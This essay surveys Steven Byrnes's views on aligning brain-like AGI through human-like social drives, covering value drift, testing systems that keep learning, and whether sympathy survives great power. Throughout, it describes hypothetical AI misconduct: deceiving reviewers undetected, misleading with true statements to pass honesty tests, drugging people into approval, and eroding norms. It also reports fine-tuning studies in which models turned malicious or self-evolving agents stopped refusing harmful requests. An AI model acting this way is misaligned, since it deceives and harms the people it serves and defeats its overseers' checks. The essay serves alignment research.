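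Suppose programmers want an AI adviser to dislike deceiving people. Reviewers label each of its reports honest or dishonest, and from these labels the AI learns an immediate good or bad feeling, from −1 to +1, about the kind of report it is considering. After early training, the thought of a misleading report produces −1.

Suppose first that the updates continue. As the AI learns more, it can write analyses that no reviewer fully understands. One of them is misleading, but the reviewers find nothing wrong and label it honest, which counts as +1. If each label corrects a fifth of the error, the AI's feeling about such reports moves from −1 to −0.6, then to −0.28, −0.02 and +0.18 after three more. After four undetected deceptions, the AI finds the idea of such a report mildly attractive. The labels have trained it to write reports that reviewers accept, and these are no longer always honest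 because the AI can now mislead reviewers without being caught.

If the programmers stop the updates before this happens, the thought of a misleading report stays at −1 permanently. But the AI goes on learning facts, and its ideas about communication change. When it learned to dislike deception, it understood deceiving somebody as telling them something false. Later it can predict what each reader will conclude from any selection of facts, so it can choose, from thousands of true statements, the twenty that will lead a minister to a particular decision. Nothing it says is false, so the thought of doing this may not trigger the old feeling. The AI might even stop thinking in terms of truth and belief and use a more exact description of how information changes a brain, which would leave the −1 attached to a concept it no longer uses.

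A person who met an unfamiliar case would think about it from several angles, notice how they felt, and reach some view. Byrnes is unsure what an AI with frozen feelings would do. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing, or build new concepts that carry no feeling and so be indifferent.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because they are under the illusion that words such as "flourishing" and "helpfulness" extend easily to strange new situations. When someone asks whether a strange way of life counts as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, and their own drives help determine the answer. An AI that had only learned the word would lack those drives. If Byrnes is right, this is one of the better arguments for copying social instincts instead of labelling a concept as desirable, since a copied drive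 could keep producing reactions to new cases.

A reader of *Perils* disagreed, pointing out that language models already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they acquired from text and later training. The reader added that human instincts let people live beside slaves for most of history without objecting. The reader thought much of morality comes from culture and argument, and that it eventually changes what people feel. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about the illusion wrongly and wanted to consider it further. He agreed that current language models are basically fine, though he credits imitation for that.

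### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes describes the learning of desires as sculpting. Over-sculpting means letting the reward function shape an AI's desires so thoroughly that the AI exploits every error in the function. For example, if people's approval is part of the reward, the AI might kidnap their families to get it. Under-sculpting means stopping the process early or limiting it, which risks leaving the AI with desires that formed under early conditions and no longer fit later ones.

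The usual remedies for overfitting, in which a program learns accidental details of its training data, don't help much here. They rely on the intended lesson being simpler than the mistaken one, and so learned first. Byrnes expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than being honest, so stopping training early would preserve the wrong lesson.

Learning can also be limited more selectively, and Byrnes believes the brain does this. In his theory, the predictors behind compassion learn only while somebody is present. In 2025 he thought this helped to explain why people don't become ruthless when they can get away with it. He gave the example of an all-powerful being, Omega, who makes somebody a daily offer. On the first day, if she presses a button, a speck of dust lands in the eye of an alien too distant for any contact, and 100,000 people escape HIV. The offers get worse until, on the tenth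 day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get her spouse a bubble tea. She refuses, even though nobody will ever know what she chose.

An AI rewarded only for visible behaviour might break a small rule without anyone noticing and gain something. After many such gains, it might learn that undetected rule-breaking benefits it, and go on to larger offences. The woman doesn't learn this because the thought of the dying aliens is itself unpleasant to her, and her brain doesn't unlearn the reaction merely because no alien is in the room.

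In the 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes withdrew part of this explanation. He had come to associate paused updates with kindness in general, which he now considers a mistake. Paused updates alone produce things like phobias and risk aversion. Someone terrified of spiders can meet thousands of harmless ones and stay terrified, because the thought of a spider sets off the reaction that should have been corrected. The woman refuses because her reward function responds to the right thing, her belief about whether the aliens are happy.

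The correction makes the project harder in one respect, because programmers can't get a kind AI just by finding the right moment to stop its desires from changing. They first need a reward that responds to other people's welfare, which is the part of human nature Byrnes is trying to understand. Pausing changes in desires is still useful because, in his theory, it keeps an observer from getting used to other people's pain, but it can't create concern for them.

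### The value drift dilemma

The same conflict arises for an AI's values as a whole. If programmers fix none of them, not even the conviction that torture is wrong, nobody can predict what the AI will want after decades of new technology and new ideas. If they fix some, they rule out moral progress on those points, and the AI may behave badly once the world has changed a lot. A society that had fixed its morals in 1700 would have kept its approval of slavery along with its disapproval of murder.

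Byrnes finds every option unacceptable. He says he used to reject a plan because of one side of a dilemma, then reject the alternative because of the other side. From this he would conclude that alignment had no solution, which he now calls foolish reasoning. Human societies have always faced both dilemmas and would face them even if AGI were impossible, so the dilemmas cannot be proof that a good future is out of reach.

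His tentative answer is mostly to let the updates continue and leave the values unlocked, as they are in people. He would rely on the AI to notice its own drift and protect the values it considered important. The truth-seeking adviser he favours would also postpone some of the danger, because it would explain ideas to people instead of putting new technology into the world. Some danger would remain, since hard thinking about philosophy can overturn a mind's basic concepts even without new technology.

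This answer depends heavily on the AI's values being good when it starts to protect them. The adviser in the example above would see no drift, because by its fourth undetected deception it would approve of deceiving. Byrnes's plan avoids this only if the AI foresees the change and dislikes it while it still values honesty. People sometimes manage that, as he does with cigarettes, but they usually know the effects of smoking before they try it.

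### What happens when current systems keep learning

No brain-like AGI exists yet, so nobody can observe how its values change. The closest evidence comes from language models that developers train further or equip with a growing memory. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, and said that AIs should enslave people. It gave answers like these about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions the researchers selected, and the original model never did. The extra training had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

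Narrow training changed the model's behavior broadly, and the apparent motive behind the examples mattered as much as the code. This supports Byrnes's fear that later learning can undo earlier values. But the experiment involved only one round of training on bad examples, and nobody knows how a model would change over years of ordinary work.

Shuai Shao and colleagues, also in 2025, studied agents that improve themselves as they work, for instance by storing records of past tasks. They found that some agents became less reliable at refusing harmful requests as their memories grew. In one example, a customer-service agent whose records associated refunds with happy customers offered refunds that nobody had requested. This is a small case of learning to satisfy the label instead of its purpose. The growing memory was enough to change the agent's behaviour, so keeping a model's weights fixed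 does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same.

Neither experiment involved innate drives. A copied drive would keep producing reward throughout an AI's life. If the drive were sympathy that responded to people's real feelings, this reward might repeatedly pull the AI's values back towards those feelings, but if the sympathy responded to smiles, the reward would keep teaching the AI to produce smiles.

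### Testing a system that will change

Developers can test a language model and then release the same weights. Users will give it requests that the testers never thought of, but the model itself will not have changed. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, and after a month of work it would have new knowledge and some new desires. The test results would then describe only an earlier version of it, and developers would have no finished version to certify.

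Copying makes this worse. Byrnes expects developers to train one AGI at great expense and then put many copies to work, each of which would keep learning on the job. A thousand copies would soon differ from one another, and the developers would have tested only the original. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong within a year, the probability that none did would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. The chances would not be independent, because the copies would share the same drives and early experience, so a sound design might keep all of them safe and a flawed one might make most of them fail in the same way.

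Developers could test how the AGI changes by running copies through years of simulated experience, starting from different childhoods, and checking whether their values converge. If Byrnes's first approximation is right, copies with the same drives should grow more alike as they gain experience of the same world. If they stayed far apart, childhood would matter more than he thinks, and programmers would have to choose it more carefully. But the simulations could not include technologies that nobody has invented yet, which Byrnes expects to separate labels from their purposes.

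Developers could also keep testing after release by pausing each copy at intervals, checking its reactions to a fixed set of cases, and restoring an earlier version if they disliked the result. Restoring an old version would erase whatever the AGI had learned in the meantime, so a company with competitors would be reluctant to do it often. The fixed cases would also become outdated. If an AGI adviser learned to mislead people with true statements but still recoiled from lying, it would pass an honesty test written in its first year.

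## Whether the drives would hold in a more powerful mind

Human social instincts evolved among people who could fight back, gossip and walk away. A brain-like AGI might have no body to injure, think 1,000 times faster than the people around it, and copy or rewrite itself. Byrnes does not assume that sympathy and the wish for approval would work the same way in such a mind. He presents both sides of the question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

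### Who counts as a person

An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose feelings trigger its concern. In Byrnes's theory, inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch largely determine who is in it. These detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ about the beings in between. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay or noticing that friends have begun to care. Byrnes has speculated that realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the Near East until around 1300–800 BC. This would explain why Mesopotamians once fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues.

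An AI's circle of concern could be too narrow, leaving it as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. An AI that managed a country's hospitals would know most patients only as rows of data, without a face or voice. In Byrnes's theory, learned predictors let people feel for somebody they have only read about, but the evidence on how much a face or a name matters is mixed. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions. A 2023 replication with about 1,000 people found no such difference.

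Power might also shrink the AI's sympathy directly. In the formula reward = P × F × A, the arousal term A rises with how much seems to be at stake with the other person, which is very little for an AI that no human can help or harm. A friend's broken ankle, which gives a reward of −0.4 when A is 1, gives only −0.02 when A is 0.05. Programmers could set a minimum for A, as Byrnes suggests for F. Parents are a partial counterexample, since they react strongly to a baby even though it has no power over them.

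An AI that feels sympathy might still learn to ignore suffering if it encountered too much of it. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares another person's distress to litter in a park. Someone may pick up a single piece, but if litter covers the grass they will sit somewhere else. An AI that followed events everywhere at once would face far more suffering than any person does, though it could also do more to help.

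The AI's compassion could also extend too far. *Social drives 1* gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Byrnes thinks Lemoine's concern was misplaced. A person who pities a teddy bear does little harm, but a powerful AI might spend resources on dolls when people needed those resources. It might even find that manufacturing smiling dolls was the easiest way to surround itself with happy faces.

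Byrnes would tune the AI's detectors to respond only to people, but any setting involves a trade-off. A detector strict enough to ignore every doll might also ignore someone with a badly scarred face or someone who communicates only by typing. Better knowledge would help somewhat, since adults who feel sorry for a teddy bear know it has no feelings and rarely give up much for it.

### Happiness by force

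An AI that cared about the right people could still force pleasure on them, because sympathy responds to how people feel, regardless of what they have chosen. According to Byrnes, sympathy gives humans some motive to put an unhappy person into an "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions, or to interrupt a struggle that the person finds meaningful. He lists lobotomies among the historical results of sympathy. People who can fake distress can also steer an agent that wants them to feel better.

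The wish for approval, which usually stops people from acting on this motive, protects less well if the AI can change how the victim feels about it. Suppose that F is 0.5 and A is 1, and that the AI drugs someone who has refused. The victim is furious for an hour (P = −1), and the AI loses 0.5. Then the drug makes the victim adore the AI (P = +1), and the AI gains 0.5 every further hour. By the end of the third hour the AI is ahead. If an AI valued people's future approval, that would then be a second reason for it to use force, whereas for a weaker agent it would be a reason not to.

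### Changing the people who approve

Byrnes's pessimist expects that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could admire it more intensely than any human can now. The pessimist starts from a theory, held by some of Byrnes's acquaintances, that people act mainly to gain prestige and deceive themselves about it. Byrnes thinks the theory explains less than its supporters claim, but he agrees that the desire for prestige is real and sometimes very strong.

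Powerful people already show a milder version of this problem. They can choose their company, and Approval Reward makes flatterers pleasant to have around. Their subordinates also want approval, especially from someone important, so even frank people can turn into flatterers. Byrnes considers himself frank, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong urge to please them. People who depended on a powerful AI would probably feel the same, so the AI could lose its honest critics without manipulating anybody.

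The optimist answers that Approval Reward also produces desires that don't aim at getting approval. People can be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and an AI cannot brainwash a character who doesn't exist. The pessimist objects that some fans write themselves into stories in which the hero compliments them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon, but the objection may be more serious for an AI than for a person, since the AI's imagined judge might gradually grow more lenient.

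### Honesty without witnesses

Even Byrnes, who cares about honesty, pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed when he is tempted to lie. His pessimist concludes that honesty may depend on some chance of exposure, however slight. Suppose that a lie would bring a gain of 1 and exposure would bring a loss of 50. A person with a 5 per cent chance of exposure has an expected loss of 2.5 and tells the truth, but an AI with a one-in-a-million chance lies because its expected loss is only 0.00005.

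People don't calculate this way in the moment. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that someone still feels some reluctance to deceive a friend even when sure the friend will never find out, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which they got caught. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing the spider can't escape doesn't immediately remove the anxiety. He claims this only for the short term, and the reluctance might fade in an AI that had deceived people thousands of times without consequences.

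The optimist points out that Byrnes worries about exposure even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. On this reading, he fears failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being. This matters because an AI that feared only exposure would be very dangerous, since it would wait until it had an excellent plan to avoid getting caught.

The pessimist replies that such pride needs contact with reality. People start behaving in strange or harmful ways when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. Speed would make the isolation worse. An AI running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a month in about 43 minutes, and more than two years between daily conversations with a supervisor.

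The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great though not absolute power in Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is weak because Lee's government detained political opponents for years without trial, and he still had to face elections and keep foreign investors. The optimist also suggests that programmers might find the mechanism that makes humans need contact with others and adjust it in an AI. The pessimist doubts this, because an AI whose reactions never updated would have other problems as its understanding changed.

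Byrnes concludes that some motives based on pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they arise only with a particular setup. He hopes for a setup in which the AI's pride in honesty grows out of its own delight in understanding things. In the discussion of *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he supports his conclusion by pointing to people who act on their self-image when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or even that those they care about most will despise them. A few such people are enough to show that a brain can work this way. But they all formed their characters among equals, and none has had anything like a superintelligence's power, so they are better evidence that the motive exists than that it would last with that much power.

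### The gradual wearing down of norms

An AI with both drives would want certain results, such as happier people, and would also want to behave well by human standards. The pessimist fears that the first desire would eventually outweigh the second even if the AI never broke a norm, because its influence would slowly change the norms until they allowed what it wanted. Suppose it offered people a harmless, pleasant drug for a minute a day and suggested increasing the daily time by a minute each week. Each increase would seem too small to refuse, but after 20 years people would spend more than 17 hours a day on the drug.

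The optimist expects the AI to notice this pattern, since its better motives need not be short-sighted. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single dominant AI could plan ahead. It might see its conduct as one story that includes both treating people well now and leaving them a good future. The pessimist accuses the optimist of inconsistency, for treating these motives as indifferent to consequences when that makes them safe and as concerned with consequences when that makes them useful. The optimist answers that Approval Reward produces a mixture of both kinds of motive.

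Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle but could still make the approach fail, and that programmers would have to balance the two drives. The optimist's argument from foresight also works only if the AI would dislike where the drift was heading. An AI that took its norms from people it was influencing might foresee the change and expect everyone, itself included, to approve of it once it had happened.

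### Copies and self-editing

If a million copies of an AI worked together at high speed, they would talk almost entirely to one another. A reader of Byrnes's post on approval-directed agents asked what would happen if such an AI wanted its copies' approval instead of people's, so that its values drifted with the group's. Copies that exchanged data would have no faces or voices, so the AI might not extend moral concern to them. But the predictors might learn to respond to them anyway, since an AI could imagine a copy's mind more easily than any other.

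An AI that could rewrite its own code might remove some of its social drives. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* that people regard a desire as truly their own largely when those they admire would approve of it. Someone whose friends admire solitary walks, for example, will see an evening spent reading in bed as a lapse. People use willpower, drugs and therapy to move towards the version of themselves they admire, but an AI could change itself at once. If it admired honest people, it might remove whatever tempted it to lie, but if it came to admire ruthless efficiency, it might remove its sympathy. Byrnes expects that an AI built on any successful plan of his would choose to keep its drives, though he admits that he has not thought about this very carefully.

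### Laboratory studies of power

*Out of Control!?*, a 2015 paper, describes psychologists' two main theories about what power does to people. The older is that power corrupts, because people who feel powerful attend to their own desires, empathise less and care less about norms. The newer is that power amplifies whatever dispositions a person already has. A 2023 review, *On power and its corrupting effects*, leans towards the older theory. It cites brain-scanning experiments in which power made people more bothered by getting less than others and less bothered by getting more.

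Overall, the evidence that power corrupts is weaker than the saying suggests. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, on what happens when experimenters briefly make people feel powerful. It found no significant overall effect on helpful behaviour. In one of its models, the estimate was −0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.28 to 0.10. The effect did vary with how visible the behaviour was to other people, as one would expect if reputation mattered. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) looked at helpful acts that could not raise the helper's status, and found that elevated power promoted them more than elevated status did.

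*When those who know do share* reports a set of experiments that gave participants important private information and counted how many pieces each one shared. When participants concentrated on the task, the powerful ones shared less, but the gap narrowed with each repetition of the experiment.

| Experiment | Participants in all conditions | Pieces shared with low power | Pieces shared with high power | Effect of power (r) |
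|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 1.71 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 123 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 185 | 1.71 | 1.37 | 0.09 |

The effect was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second. In the third, when participants' goal was the group's success, powerful and powerless people shared the same amount, 2.06 pieces each on average.

Other work favours the amplification theory. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. Lamprinakos, a marketing researcher, and four colleagues reported in 2024 that power can raise or lower cheating, depending on which thoughts it makes people more confident in. A review of more than 400 studies, led by Tyler Sabey, found that power works more through emotion than through thinking and amplifies leaders' existing traits, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business article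 *Why power makes people bolder* (2026).

However, good character does not always protect people from the effects of power. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had volunteers act as leaders and divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers, or more freedom to choose, took more at the group's expense. Those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

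### Officials and rulers

People in real positions of power face greater temptations than people in laboratory studies. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from countries with more corruption left more fines unpaid, while those from Norway and Sweden left none. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98 per cent. Some diplomats therefore obeyed the rules when they could have ignored them, but most of the misconduct happened only because the rules were not enforced.

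Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found a similar pattern in audits of Brazilian towns, where mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent less money than those who could not. Both studies are more about punishment than detection. New York, for example, knew whose cars it had ticketed.

Leopold II came closer to unchecked power. He answered to a parliament as king of Belgium, and during his reign the country extended the vote and restricted child labour. He was also the sole owner of the Congo Free State, where he answered to almost nobody and his agents took hostages and mutilated people to enforce rubber quotas. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that accountability explains the contrast between his two governments better than racism does, and notes that Mobutu, a Congolese dictator, later plundered the same country. But Leopold never visited the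 Congo, so he also never saw the faces of the people he ruled there. The abuses could reflect a lack of accountability, the exclusion of the Congolese from his moral circle, or both.

These findings apply to AI only loosely. A volunteer who feels powerful for ten minutes is still supervised by an experimenter, and even Leopold eventually had to give up the Congo under foreign pressure. Human rulers also have drives that Byrnes would leave out, such as the wish to be feared, and often got their positions because they wanted power. If power mainly amplifies existing traits, designers who got an AI's character right would have less to fear from making it powerful. But a slight flaw that did little harm in a weak AI could do great harm in a powerful one.

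### Intelligence and good conduct

Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in humans, though some people hope that a much more intelligent mind would also be morally better. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom he considers an all-round good person, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics.

Larger samples do show a modest link. In 2012, Thomas Frisell and colleagues reported that among about 700,000 Swedish men, those who scored lower on an intelligence test at conscription were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. The association was about half as strong when they compared full brothers, so family background accounts for some of it. Convictions also miss offenders who were clever enough to avoid getting caught.

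More intelligent people may behave better mainly because they see that good behavior benefits them. In a 2019 study, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had groups with higher and lower intelligence test scores play repeated games in which players could cooperate or cheat. The higher-scoring groups cooperated much more in the long run, chiefly in games where cheating brought a quick gain but a later loss. That reason to cooperate would not restrain an AI whose partners could never make it suffer a later loss.

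A reader of Byrnes's post on approval-directed agents made a related objection to using good people as proof that a good AGI is possible. The reader argued that people's goodness might depend on their limits, including limited intelligence, and that if designers gave an AI the same limits, somebody else could copy the design and remove them. Byrnes agrees that the proof needs heavy caveats, but thinks a version of it still works because designers don't need to reproduce the whole range of human character.

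### Competition from less scrupulous AIs

Competition could undo a good design even if the first copies behaved well. A company might find that its AI lost sales by telling customers the truth, or spent time on people who brought in no money, and weaken the drives responsible. Programmers who could remove spite from the reward function could also remove sympathy. Byrnes also expects a strong incentive to let AGIs act independently. Someone who could use them to start 100,000 businesses at once would have little reason to start one and supervise it closely.

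One reader expected commercial pressure to have the opposite effect, because companies want products they can trust and would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of a severe failure. Byrnes replied that reliability doesn't help if the system's aims are bad, just as the target of a coup is better off if the plotters have dementia. Although buyers can check whether an AI does its job, they can't easily check what it would do with more power.

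A small advantage could matter a lot over time. Suppose kind AIs start with 99 per cent of the AI economy and grow by 50 per cent a year, while ruthless ones start with 1 per cent and double every year. The ruthless ones would catch up in about 16 years. Kind AIs would probably see this coming and could support laws against ruthless designs or refuse to trade with them. Customers might also pay more for an AI they trusted.

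In the scenario Byrnes plans for, rival groups are only months behind, which may be too little time for laws or reputation to work. An AI that stopped every rival by itself would no longer face competition that pushed it towards selfishness. But it would have no equals to hold it to account, and its kindness would have to survive the extreme imbalance of power that Byrnes's pessimist fears most.
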